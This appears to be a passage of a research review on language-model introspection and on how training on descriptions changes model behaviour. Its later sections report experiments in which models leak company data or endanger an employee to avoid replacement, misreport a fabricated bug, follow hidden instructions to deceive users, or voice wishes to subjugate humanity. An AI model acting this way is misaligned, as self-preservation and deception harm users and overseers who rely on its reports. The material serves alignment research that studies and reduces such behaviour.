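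On this view, a correct name comes from the injection itself, which keeps pushing the model towards the concept while it writes. Qwen's timing fits this explanation, since its wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words and its correct names after 15 to 43, depending on the layer. When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it about as often as before but mentioned the concept less, at least when the injection was in the later layers.

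For injections in layers 20 to 40, however, stopping early made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept, so some information about the concept must have remained after the injection ended. The wrong guesses also can't show how the model arrived at the right ones, because it could have had full information about the concept on some trials and none on others.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first part of a conversation, whose text they had fixed in advance. They then removed the injection and asked the model about it in the second part. When they asked a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When the prompt also contained a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the probability was 0.8% without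 an injection and 39.9% with one.

The model could also identify some of the injected concepts from a list of nine. In the best condition, it identified "programming" in 99.9% of the trials where that concept was injected and "death" in 89% of its trials, but it never identified "cats" or "bread". The researchers measured how well the choices matched the injections in bits, from 0 for no relationship to 3.17 for a perfect match. The best of 24 ways of asking gave 1.66 bits. They read these choices from a layer near the end of the network because the last few layers weakened the signal.

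This counts against the claim that the models have no information about the concept. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection may have lasting effects without the model recognising them. Activity left over from "death" could make that item on the list more likely, just as it would make the word more likely in a story. The experiment does not distinguish this effect from recognition.

The results also depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. In the study by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, a vague question preceded by meaningless filler text gave the highest accuracy, 84%. The explanatory document that helped Qwen reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75% to 38%. Lederman and Mahowald found that an injection could make Qwen affirm other strange claims. At one setting where Qwen detected injections well, in 29% of coherent replies it reported feeling as though it had hands, and in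 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than it affirmed either of these claims, so a tendency to affirm strange claims explains only part of the effect.

### Tampering or ordinary influence

In Lindsey's experiment, "someone changed my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on the same trials. A model that could detect only the second would get a perfect score. To separate them, Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. The prompt made the model's state unusual, but nobody directly changed its activations.

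Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, detecting a fair number of injections with few false alarms on normal trials. But they also classified many of the "obsession" trials as injections, an understandable mistake because the only other answer available was that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues therefore ran a version with three answers: no intervention, an intervention through the text, and an intervention on the activations. Llama performed close to chance and mostly chose an intervention on the activations, while Qwen mostly chose no intervention. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced the original effect but failed the three-answer version.

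Singh and colleagues' result shows that these models' reports do not specifically track tampering, but the reports could still come from the models' own processing. Someone who suddenly feels anxious may be right about the feeling without knowing whether coffee or bad news caused it, and a model could similarly register an unusual state without knowing its source. Singh and colleagues accept this point. They could not run the test on Lindsey's models, because outsiders cannot change Claude's activations. In one of Lindsey's other experiments, Opus 4.1 could report a concept injected over a sentence and also copy the sentence correctly, so it did not simply confuse the injection with text. That experiment did not include an instruction designed to make the model think about something.

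For introspection in the strong sense, Singh and colleagues also require a representation about another representation, such as one meaning "my normal processing has changed", and not just sensitivity to an internal state. They compare this with reflective programs, such as those 3-Lisp allows, which can inspect their own state. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever activity became strong enough would detect many injections without representing anything about the system's own thoughts. Its answers could be identical to those of a system that monitored itself, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell the two apart.

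### From the injection to the answer

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced the route from injection to report in Gemma 3 27B. They found "gate" features in the later layers that push the model towards answering "No" and are most active when nothing has been injected. An injection activates many features in earlier layers, which the researchers call evidence carriers, and these suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "Yes". When the researchers kept the injection but reset the main gate features to their values from a normal run, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The model's ability to name the injected concept fell much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%.

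This shows that the report depends on the injection through a particular internal route, which supports grounding and internality. It also supports Lederman and Mahowald's view that detection and naming are largely separate, and counts against the idea that some concepts happen to lie along a direction that means "yes". If they did, pushing the activations along a line could cause detection in only one direction. But for pairs of easily detected concepts, both directions caused detection in 23.3% of cases.

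However, the gates look rather like the simple rule that Singh and colleagues described. They respond to how far activity departs from normal in either direction, and nothing in the circuit obviously represents a thought as a thought. It is therefore unclear whether Gemma meets Lindsey's fourth criterion, even though its report clearly depends on an internal state.

The ability to detect injections reliably came from a late stage of training. Before fine-tuning, Gemma reported an injected thought about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published versions from each stage, fine-tuning on example conversations did not help, and false alarms were still more common than detections. The next stage taught the model to prefer the better of two answers, after which detections exceeded false alarms by 9.8 percentage points. Data from any single subject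 area produced some improvement, so the model probably did not learn the ability from examples of introspection.

Training can also suppress reports. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3%. A model's denial that it notices anything may therefore reflect how it learned to talk about itself.

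*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether models could tell where a concept had been injected. The model read ten labelled words, and the researchers injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to answer with a label or "none", and the researchers scored only the first token of its answer so that it could not use its own words as evidence. Three models with 4 to 12 billion weights named the right position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. When there was no injection, they answered "none" in 63% to 89% of trials.

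Zou and colleagues found two groups of attention heads, the units that make up an attention component. "Gate heads" affected whether the model reported a position, and one or two "router heads" affected which position it reported. They then combined the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one word with the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the word from the router heads' run in 38% to 40% of trials and the word from the gate heads' run in 3% to 5%. The reported position therefore depends on identifiable parts of the network that carry information about the injection. In reply to Singh and colleagues, Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an internal change is itself a form of introspection if the report meets Lindsey's criteria.

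Finding an injection may not require much self-knowledge, though. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, November 2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine sentences and altered its activations at one of them. Early in pretraining, a probe could identify the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). In the finished base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. A probe could even locate the injection above chance in untrained networks with random weights. An injection evidently leaves a trace that is easy to find, and to report it, a model may only need to convert that trace into a sentence number. It is much less clear that the same ability would help a model report how it adds, because nothing marks each step of an ordinary calculation so plainly.

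Many open models fail to report whether an intervention has changed anything. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (August 2026), Ferrara tested eight models with between 0.5 and 15 billion weights. Their reports had an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing. Probes detected interventions from the activations with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in another. A model trained to make this kind of report was right on all 100 interventions and all 100 controls. One Qwen model always gave the same yes-or-no answer but stated lower confidence after an intervention, so some information about the intervention still reached its output.

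Zou and colleagues also used small models, so model size doesn't explain why the two studies' results differ. But they had chosen the layer, strength and concepts that worked best, and their prompt listed the possible locations. Together, the studies suggest that information about an internal change is usually available, and that whether a model reports it depends on the type of change, the question and the model's training.

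### Predicting its own answers

Testing a model's reports about ordinary behaviour, such as adding 36 and 59, requires a different kind of experiment because nothing is injected. In *Looking Inward*, an early example, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own answers to questions they had not been asked. For example, a model had to give the second character of the word it would use to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". The models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning.

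To test for privileged access, the researchers trained a second model to predict the first model's behaviour, using the same examples. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Even when given more examples of Llama's behaviour, GPT-4o still predicted it less accurately than Llama did.

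The model's predictions about itself also changed when its behaviour changed. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed how it answered other questions. They did not train it on any predictions about its new behaviour. Afterwards, its predictions matched its new answers 35.4% of the time and its old answers 21.7%. Predictions based on a fixed belief about its earlier behaviour would not have shifted this way.

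Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself by working out the answer it would give and then reading off the second character. This would also explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer answers, such as the main character of a story, which a model cannot work out in one run. If Binder and colleagues are right, the model uses the process that produces its answer to make the prediction, but the prediction doesn't describe that process. For example, a model could correctly predict that its answer to 36 + 59 would end in 5 and still be wrong about how it adds.

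Models did not always predict their own behaviour better than another model did. When asked whether Llama would change an answer after a user said, "Are you sure?", Llama predicted correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o, which had learned from examples of Llama's behaviour, did so 76.5% of the time.

A stricter test compares a model with another that has nearly identical knowledge. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) asked 21 open models direct questions about grammar and word prediction and compared each model's answers with its own probabilities. They then checked whether the answers predicted the model's own probabilities better than the similar model could.

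Suppose two such models both give "The dogs bark" a higher probability than "The dogs barks". If one of them says that "The dogs bark" is correct, its answer matches the other model's probabilities as well as its own. The answer could have come from general knowledge of English. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) explain in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* that similarity between models largely accounted for the apparent advantage of self-report in these tests.

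The result does not contradict that of Binder and colleagues, who trained their models to predict themselves and compared models from different companies. But it shows how much the choice of observer matters. A model may appear to have privileged access when the observer is an unrelated model, but lose that advantage when the observer is a closely related one.

### Habits and preferences learned from examples

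Models can also describe habits they have acquired from examples alone. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Betley and colleagues trained models on decisions that favoured risk, without any text saying that the models were risk-seeking. When asked about themselves in a new conversation, the models described themselves, with significant accuracy, as risk-seeking.

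The models could not have repeated a description from the fine-tuning examples, because the examples contained none. But the same training may have produced both the habit and the description without either causing the other. Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett call the general problem causal bypassing: an intervention makes a self-report accurate, but the state being reported does not cause the report. Later work by Bozoukov and colleagues, mentioned by Lederman and Mahowald, found that a single vector specific to the habit could capture this kind of self-awareness. Such a vector might make a model more likely both to take risks and to use the word "risky", in which case neither would depend on the other.

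Plunkett and colleagues looked for more detailed reports. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each with a random set of preferences over five features. Macbeth, for instance, chose between flats. With only two features, the method works like this: suppose Macbeth's weight for ceiling height is 80 and his weight for floor area is −50, and each feature runs from 0 for the lowest value to 1 for the highest. A flat with the highest ceiling and the largest area scores 80 − 50 = 30. One with a middling ceiling and the smallest area scores 40 + 0 = 40, so Macbeth takes the second flat. In general, an option's score is

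*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₅*x*₅,

where each *w* is a weight and each *x* is the value of a feature.

The training examples contained only choices, not the weights. After training, the researchers used new choices to estimate how heavily each model weighed each feature, and asked the model in separate conversations to state its weights. The correlation between stated and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The weights stated by the original models, which had not seen the choices, had correlations of 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats can't explain the result.

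Because each report came in a new conversation, the model had no access to its earlier choices or the activations behind them. Instead, it might have drawn on preferences stored in its weights, or worked through the choice described in the question and noticed what mattered. The prompt encouraged the second approach by presenting two options and asking the model how heavily it weighed each feature. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether either model introspected.

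The stated weights also seem closer to descriptions of a tendency than of a process. The researchers estimated the true weights by fitting a formula to the model's choices. In Quine's terms, the formula fits the behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show that the formula guides it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers fit the rules of column addition too. A model could correctly report that ceiling height affects its choices more than floor area does, without any access to how it combines the two.

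In a study published in October 2026, Atkinson and colleagues examined the internals of a model trained in this way. They saved Qwen3 32B at two points in training. At the earlier point, its choices correlated strongly with the intended preferences (0.82), but its stated weights correlated only weakly with its choices (0.25). At the later point, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The model made choices that followed the intended preferences before its reports became accurate, and it was never trained on reports.

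The researchers then added small sets of extra weights to each version and trained them on one new character at a time. This gave 32 pairs of models that chose about equally well but differed in the accuracy of their reports. For each model, they measured which of the extra weights mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. The average similarity between these two patterns, where 1 means identical, was 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. The weights that mattered most for choosing were in the same layer as those that mattered most for reporting in the accurate models, but 11 layers later in the inaccurate ones.

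They also kept only the extra weights that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer sets of weights to recover a given share of the effect. This is good evidence that their choices and reports depend on some of the same machinery, and that the preferences need to be stored early enough in the network for the reporting process to use them. In a related experiment that supports this, Qwen3 14B reported its preferences poorly after training on all 40 of its layers, but much better when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

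A model's reports and decisions could share machinery in two ways. The report might depend on the process of deciding, or both might depend on the same stored preferences. In the second case, changing the preferences would change both the report and the decision, but the report would be grounded only in what the model prefers, and we could learn nothing from it about how the model decides. The results of Atkinson and colleagues fit this second possibility at least as well as the first.

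The measure distinguishes accurate from inaccurate reporters better as groups than as individuals, because their scores overlap. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", meaning that it gives a true report for reasons unrelated to its choices.

### Training a model to explain itself

Training can improve self-reports. Plunkett and colleagues trained their models to state the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlation rose from 0.54 to 0.74 for GPT-4o and from 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. For characters whose preferences the researchers had never instilled, it rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70, respectively. The highest correlation found in studies of people is about 0.80.

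The improvement extended to new characters, so the models had not simply memorised correct reports. They may have learned to make better use of information about their own preferences, or something less interesting, such as how to use a scale from −100 to 100 to express preferences they could already access. Macar and colleagues found something similar with injected concepts. Adding one trained vector to Gemma's activations raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points, without false alarms. They think the vector mainly made the model more likely to report what it could already detect.

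Atkinson and colleagues mention a 2025 study in which Li and colleagues trained models to explain computations. A model needed considerably fewer examples to learn to explain itself than to learn to explain another model. This suggests that some of the information the model needs is already available inside it. The result doesn't establish that each explanation depends on the computation it describes, because a model could use the same information to form a good general theory of how it works.

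Training on accurate reports can reward such a theory. Suppose a model learns to report when it is uncertain, and the long questions in its training are mostly hard. It could score well by reporting uncertainty whenever a question is long. Rubin and colleagues cite Tang and colleagues, who found that accurate reports of an internal signal can rely on other information that varies with it, and that training on interventions reduces this reliance. In the example, researchers would change the model's internal uncertainty without changing the question, and reward only the reports that reflected the change.

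Researchers could try the same approach on addition. They could alter the features for the rough estimate in many sums, leave the text of each sum unchanged, and train the model to report the alterations. If its reports then matched alterations not used in training, they would depend on how the model was adding.

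## How training on descriptions changes what a model does

Researchers can train a language model on statements about a behaviour, without any examples of it, and the model may then behave that way. This seems to be a counterexample to the pattern in Yudkowsky's edge-detection example, where a person's beliefs about eyesight can change without affecting what they see.

### The Pangolin experiment

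Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, made up seven chatbots and fine-tuned language models on descriptions of them. According to one description, a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German. The researchers then prompted the model to respond as Pangolin to a question in English, such as one about the weather. The correct reply was in German, but the training documents contained no replies by Pangolin and the prompt did not mention German. The model also had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

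Out-of-context reasoning is Berglund and colleagues' name for a model's ability to draw on information from its training documents when it answers a prompt only indirectly related to them. They chose the name because researchers often call the text a model is processing its context.

Training on varied descriptions raised the model's score more than training on repeated ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 2% across the seven chatbots before training. After training on 300 copies of one sentence about each chatbot, it scored at most 6%, an increase the researchers attributed to noise in their scoring. After training on 300 paraphrases instead, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", it scored 17%.

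Larger models did better. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions when asked new questions, but they were much worse at acting on them, partly because small models do these tasks badly even with the description in the prompt.

In a harder version, the prompt referred to "Latent's AI assistant" and did not name Pangolin. Some documents stated that a company called Latent had released Pangolin, and others that Pangolin answers in German, but none mentioned both Latent and German. The best model averaged 9% across the seven chatbots. There were some clear successes, though. With one prompt, for example, GPT-3 answered most of the Pangolin questions in German.

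These models are old, so the scores are a poor guide to how often a current model would succeed. The experiment is more useful for showing that training on the descriptions affected which existing skills the model used. GPT-3 had learned German in pretraining, and the documents about Pangolin taught it none. The other chatbots' tasks, such as giving the opposite of an adjective or a country's dialling code, were familiar too. Berglund and colleagues noted that a task with no examples in pretraining would be a tougher test.

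### A head start for Axolotl

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested whether descriptions make a behaviour easier to learn from examples. They invented Axolotl, a chatbot that uses words beginning with a vowel, and trained GPT-4o on questions and answers that described Axolotl and two other chatbots. Then they trained both this model and an unaltered GPT-4o on seven rounds of 50 sample answers, none of which named Axolotl. Words beginning with a vowel made up 30–40% of each answer in the first round and over 90% in the last.

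After four rounds, about half the words in the first model's own answers began with a vowel. The other model needed all seven rounds to reach the same share. Training the smaller GPT-4o mini on the descriptions made no significant difference.

A weakness of the comparison is that the second model was not trained on any chatbot descriptions. Training on descriptions also made the first model's answers shorter, and the researchers do not know how this affected the result. A third model, trained only on descriptions of the other two chatbots, would have shown whether the improvement came from the information about Axolotl.

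### What fine-tuning adds inside the model

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked for the change that produces this kind of generalisation. In one task, a version of Betley and colleagues' risk experiment, Gemma 3 12B learned to choose the safer of two options, then had to describe itself. In another, it saw the inputs and outputs of a function under a code name, such as one that turns *x* into 3*x* + 2, then had to describe the function. Both tasks go from examples to a description, whereas Pangolin, which they did not use, goes from a description to behaviour.

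The researchers trained a small set of extra weights in a single layer. These weights could add a different vector to the model's activations at every token. The researchers compared the vectors added at 20 tokens of a training example with those added at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the vectors lay along the same line, so the training had done little more than push the activations in one fixed direction, whatever the text was about.

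A single fixed vector could also replace the extra weights. When the researchers trained one from scratch, the model generalised at least as well as it had with ordinary fine-tuning. They also translated the vector for safe choices into words. The top ten included "lowering", "cautious" and "reductions", the unrelated word "clarinet", and several words in other languages with meanings similar to the first three.

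Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already had a general representation of caution that many parts of the network use. Fine-tuning produces a vector that pushes the activations towards this representation, and the model's choices and self-descriptions then change together. In the experiments with functions, they added the vector only at the code name, so it worked rather like a definition of that name. Training on documents about Pangolin might similarly attach something to the name that pushes the model towards German.

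That extension is a guess, and the account is incomplete even for the tasks tested. The vectors for functions and cities did not translate into meaningful words. Retraining the same vector from a different starting point produced a noticeably different direction, so there is no single "3*x* + 2" direction.

### Model Spec Midtraining

AI companies shape their models' values using written descriptions of how the models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. The standard method is to fine-tune the model on conversations in which it follows the document, but the same conversations may fit several different values. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a stage called midtraining between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict generated documents that discuss the specification and the reasons behind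 it.

Training a model on documents that explain its preferences can change how it generalizes from later fine-tuning. In one experiment, two copies of Llama 3.1 8B learned from different documents in midtraining, then from the same statements of preference in fine-tuning, such as liking cream cheese better than Brie. One copy's documents explained these preferences by a commitment to affordable things, and the other's by a commitment to American culture. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second gave more pro-American answers to questions about economic and cultural issues.

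The two copies would be hard to tell apart by their cheese preferences alone, like the Danish schoolboys in Quine's example, but they answer questions about art and politics differently. Midtraining without the cheese conversations affected those answers less, so the documents and conversations worked best together.

Li and colleagues then ran a more serious test, in which the model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and can try to prevent this by leaking company data or endangering an employee. They wrote a specification for this test that explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The table gives the share of trials in which the model took a harmful action.

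| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of the added training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The fine-tuning conversations were single exchanges, quite unlike a long task with email. Midtraining also let the models reach a given result with 10 to 60 times fewer conversations. But with up to 80,000 conversations that included written reasoning, fine-tuning alone matched midtraining on Qwen3, and both methods brought harmful actions close to zero. On this test, at least, the documents seem to have reduced the number of examples the model needed, and enough examples could replace them.

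The content of the specification mattered too. Li and colleagues wrote one version with five bare rules, a second that explained the reason for each rule, and a third, as long as the second, that split the rules into many smaller ones. Both longer versions reduced harmful behaviour, but they differed more in how often a model reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the smaller rules and 2% with the explanations. Like Ryle's chess pupil, a model still has to apply the rules it has learned, and knowing a rule's purpose may make it less likely to apply the rule in a way that defeats that purpose.

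OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. In October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec around five values, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. The company is exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter. Publishing the new version did not retrain the models, and according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect it.

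### Stories about good and bad AI

Even without a specification, a model learns a lot about AI from its training text, including stories in which AI systems deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text makes models behave worse. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied only the material about AI. For some models, they added generated documents, about 1% of the training text, in which an AI faced a high-stakes decision and chose well or badly.

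The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions as an AI assistant. One action was harmful but useful to the AI, such as avoiding shutdown. The researchers had generated thousands of documents about situations similar to those in the first set of questions, but none for the second set, which came from textbooks.

| Training text | Harmful choices, first set | Harmful choices, second set |
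|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about good AI | 9% | 6% |

Documents about good AI had a much larger effect than documents about bad AI, and the effect extended to the second set of questions. It also lasted through fine-tuning. The model trained on documents about good AI made harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text, after both had identical fine-tuning and a prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Tice and colleagues call the tendency that a model brings from pretraining its "alignment prior".

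The idea that bad descriptions produce bad behaviour had less support. After fine-tuning, the model trained on documents about bad AI did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that later training can more easily correct a behaviour the model has already learned to represent. The questions were multiple-choice, so a model could do well by recognising which option the AI in such a story would pick, but that may not be enough for it to do the right thing in the middle of a long task.

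OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested this on a model about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about good AI, another on the same number about bad AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three copies in reasoning, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. They left out safety training to make the effects of the documents easier to see.

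On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the copies scored in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. The copy trained on documents about good AI and the copy trained on documents about bad AI scored about the same on five of seven conversation tests, which covered behaviour such as deception and blackmail. The first did better on the blackmail test, and the second did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. Both did at least as well as the copy with no extra documents. On tests where the model had to act as an agent, the three copies did not differ significantly on average.

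In situations unlike those in the stories, whether the fictional AI behaved well or badly made little consistent difference to the model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests that documents showing either good or bad behaviour may make the subject more prominent for the model, which could help it learn good behaviour in later training. The researchers used only one type of document, and perhaps too few of them. Their results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, who used documents about the model's own values and included relevant examples in later training, whereas OpenAI trained its copies on fictional scenarios and then on mathematics and programming.

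### Tying unrelated behaviours together

If documents can help a model draw the intended lesson from later examples, they may also lead it to an unintended one. For *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote documents about Ducky, a character who explains science in the style of a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. After training on 1,000 of these documents, mixed with ordinary web text, the models showed almost no sign of either behaviour.

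The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 examples of science explained in the rubber-duck style, none of which concerned friendship. The models began to tell users to let their friendships drift away. Models given only this fine-tuning never did so. The same thing happened with two other characters, including Quanquer, an alien who studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity. Models that had learned about Quanquer and were then trained only to express an interest in quantum mechanics began to say they wanted to subjugate people. Across the three characters and two models, the behaviour missing from the fine-tuning examples appeared in 23% to 93% of answers to relevant questions.

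Hahm and colleagues call such a link a behavioural coupling. The coupling was fairly specific, since the Quanquer model expressed a wish to conquer humanity in at most 10% of answers when they trained it to be interested in chemistry or AI. For a third character, which loves owls and acacia trees, this specificity may have come directly from the documents, because the instructions for generating them included the claim that anyone who prefers a different animal also prefers a different tree.

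Couplings could also form a chain. The researchers added documents about another character, who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. Training on the rubber-duck style then led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of answers, even though no document mentioned both rubber ducks and whisky.

The zero scores after the first stage show that a description can have a large effect on later training without changing present behaviour. Researchers can sometimes see a trace of the description before that training. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examines a model trained on documents about ways to cheat in programming tasks. When the model began replying to an ordinary request for code, words such as "fake" and "secretly" were active in its J-space, before any reinforcement learning had rewarded it for cheating.

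### Training on a reflection that never comes

The same Anthropic researchers used the J-space to design a training method. In their account, a model reasons silently with representations of things it could say. Training it to mention honesty if someone stopped it and asked for its thoughts should therefore make honesty more active in its reasoning, even when nobody asks. They call the method counterfactual reflection training and tried it on Claude Haiku 4.5:

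1. They collected ten thousand unfinished tasks and stopped each at a random point. In one, the model had just disabled part of a program to get rid of a failing test.
2. They added a question, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. They gave the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution and had it write a reflection that applied the relevant ones to the task.
4. They deleted the principles and trained the model to produce the reflection from the task and the question alone.

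The model did not train on better ways of doing the tasks, and nobody asked it to reflect during the tests. In the first test, it had to write a progress report after taking over from an agent that had failed to find a software bug and then created one by editing the code. On a scale from 0 (admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting the bug as real), its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In the second test, it played professional roles with hidden instructions to mislead, such as a legal assistant who exaggerates risks to increase fees. Its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, mainly because it more often refused and told the user about the instruction.

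The researchers found that words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" had become more active in the J-space before the model began to answer. To test whether this activity caused the improvement, they removed the directions for such words from both the original and the trained model.

| | Original model | Trained model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Bug report, directions removed | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
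| Hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Hidden instructions, directions removed | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

In the bug report test, the removal undid nearly all of the improvement and left the original model unchanged, which is strong evidence that the improvement depended on those concepts. In the second test, the removal also made the original model more deceptive, so the trained model's rise from 0.05 to 0.23 is partly a general effect of the removal. About three-quarters of the trained model's advantage remained, and that part must depend on something other than the removed directions.

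### Consulting a description or acting from habit

A model might answer as Pangolin for either of two reasons. It may consult the description, recalling as it processes the prompt that Pangolin answers in German and answering in German as a result. The online shop's software works this way when it reads the delivery policy for each order. Alternatively, training may have turned the description into a disposition, a habit of answering in German whenever the prompt refers to Pangolin. The model might still be able to state the fact, but the stored fact would not influence its answers, just as a program's source code does not influence a version that has already been compiled.

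Both explanations predict an answer in German, so more tests of the same kind can't separate them. Changing the description after training could.

| Change | If the model consults the description | If it acts from habit |
|---|---|---|
| Erase its knowledge of what Pangolin does | It stops answering in German | It continues to answer in German |
| Train it on documents that give Pangolin's language as French | It switches to French once it can recall the new fact | It recalls "French" but continues in German, at least for a while |

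None of these studies ran either test. Hahm and colleagues came close when they trained a model away from the second behaviour in a coupling and found that later fine-tuning no longer produced it. But they had suppressed the behaviour itself, which should have this effect under either explanation.

Some results suggest that models consult the descriptions they have learned. GPT-3 answered in German as Latent's assistant, which required connecting facts from two sets of documents. Hahm and colleagues found that couplings can take effect without examples. They instructed a model trained on documents about Ducky to explain things like a rubber duck, and it discouraged friendships in 45% of its answers to relevant questions. A model not trained on the documents never did so. The first model had not practised either behaviour, so its knowledge of Ducky must have affected its answers in some way.

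However, the model may not have used that knowledge as a premise in an inference. Imran and colleagues describe a simpler possibility, that training on descriptions places a chatbot's name and its behaviour close together in the model's internal representations, so that activating one also activates the other. To distinguish this from reasoning, they suggest asking the model which chatbot would *not* have written a given answer, or whether its own name is that of an amphibian. A model that reasons with the descriptions could answer either question, but association alone would not be enough. Both questions test for what Stich called inferential integration.

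Habit better explains other results, especially after training on examples or rewards. Berglund and colleagues further trained a small Llama model to write film reviews, giving it up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 points for writing in German. The prompt did not mention the reward for German. A model that had already trained on the documents about Pangolin soon discovered this reward and wrote 88% of its reviews in German, while a model trained on the same documents without those about Pangolin never discovered it. Afterwards, the first model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot. The rewards had made the behaviour independent of the description that first led to it, which is similar to the effect of practice in ACT-R.

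The Axolotl experiment supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Imran and colleagues asked GPT-4o for its name after each round of examples. It called itself Axolotl more often up to the second round, then less often, apart from a brief rise in the fifth. By the sixth round, it was less likely to use the name than before it had seen any examples. Its use of vowel words, however, increased sharply in the fourth round and stayed above that of the other model. If it had been choosing words by recalling who it was, we would expect its use of the name and of vowel words to rise and fall together. But the researchers mention that the later rounds may only have damaged its ability to state the name.

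The fixed vectors that Wang and colleagues found also look more like a habit than a lookup, since they push the model in the same direction whether or not the text is relevant. Counterfactual reflection training fits neither explanation neatly. The trained model's honesty about the invented bug depended on concepts that were active while it worked, as a lookup would require. But those concepts were single words such as "honestly", and there is no evidence that the model recalled a principle and applied it. Training seems to have given the model a habit of activating concepts related to honesty, which then affected what it wrote.

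Most plausibly, descriptions first affect behaviour through content the model activates as it answers, and training on examples or rewards can then establish the behaviour without the descriptions. The reward experiment is the best evidence for this because both stages appear in one model.

Under either explanation, the counterexample is weaker than it first seems. The descriptions determined which language, style or value the model expressed, but the model used machinery from earlier training to express it. They also described a chatbot's behavior, such as answering in German, rather than how a network computes its answers. Document training could, however, provide the missing test of a model's belief about how it adds. Researchers could train Claude 3.5 Haiku on thousands of documents stating that it adds by some other method, then again trace how it computes 36 + 59.
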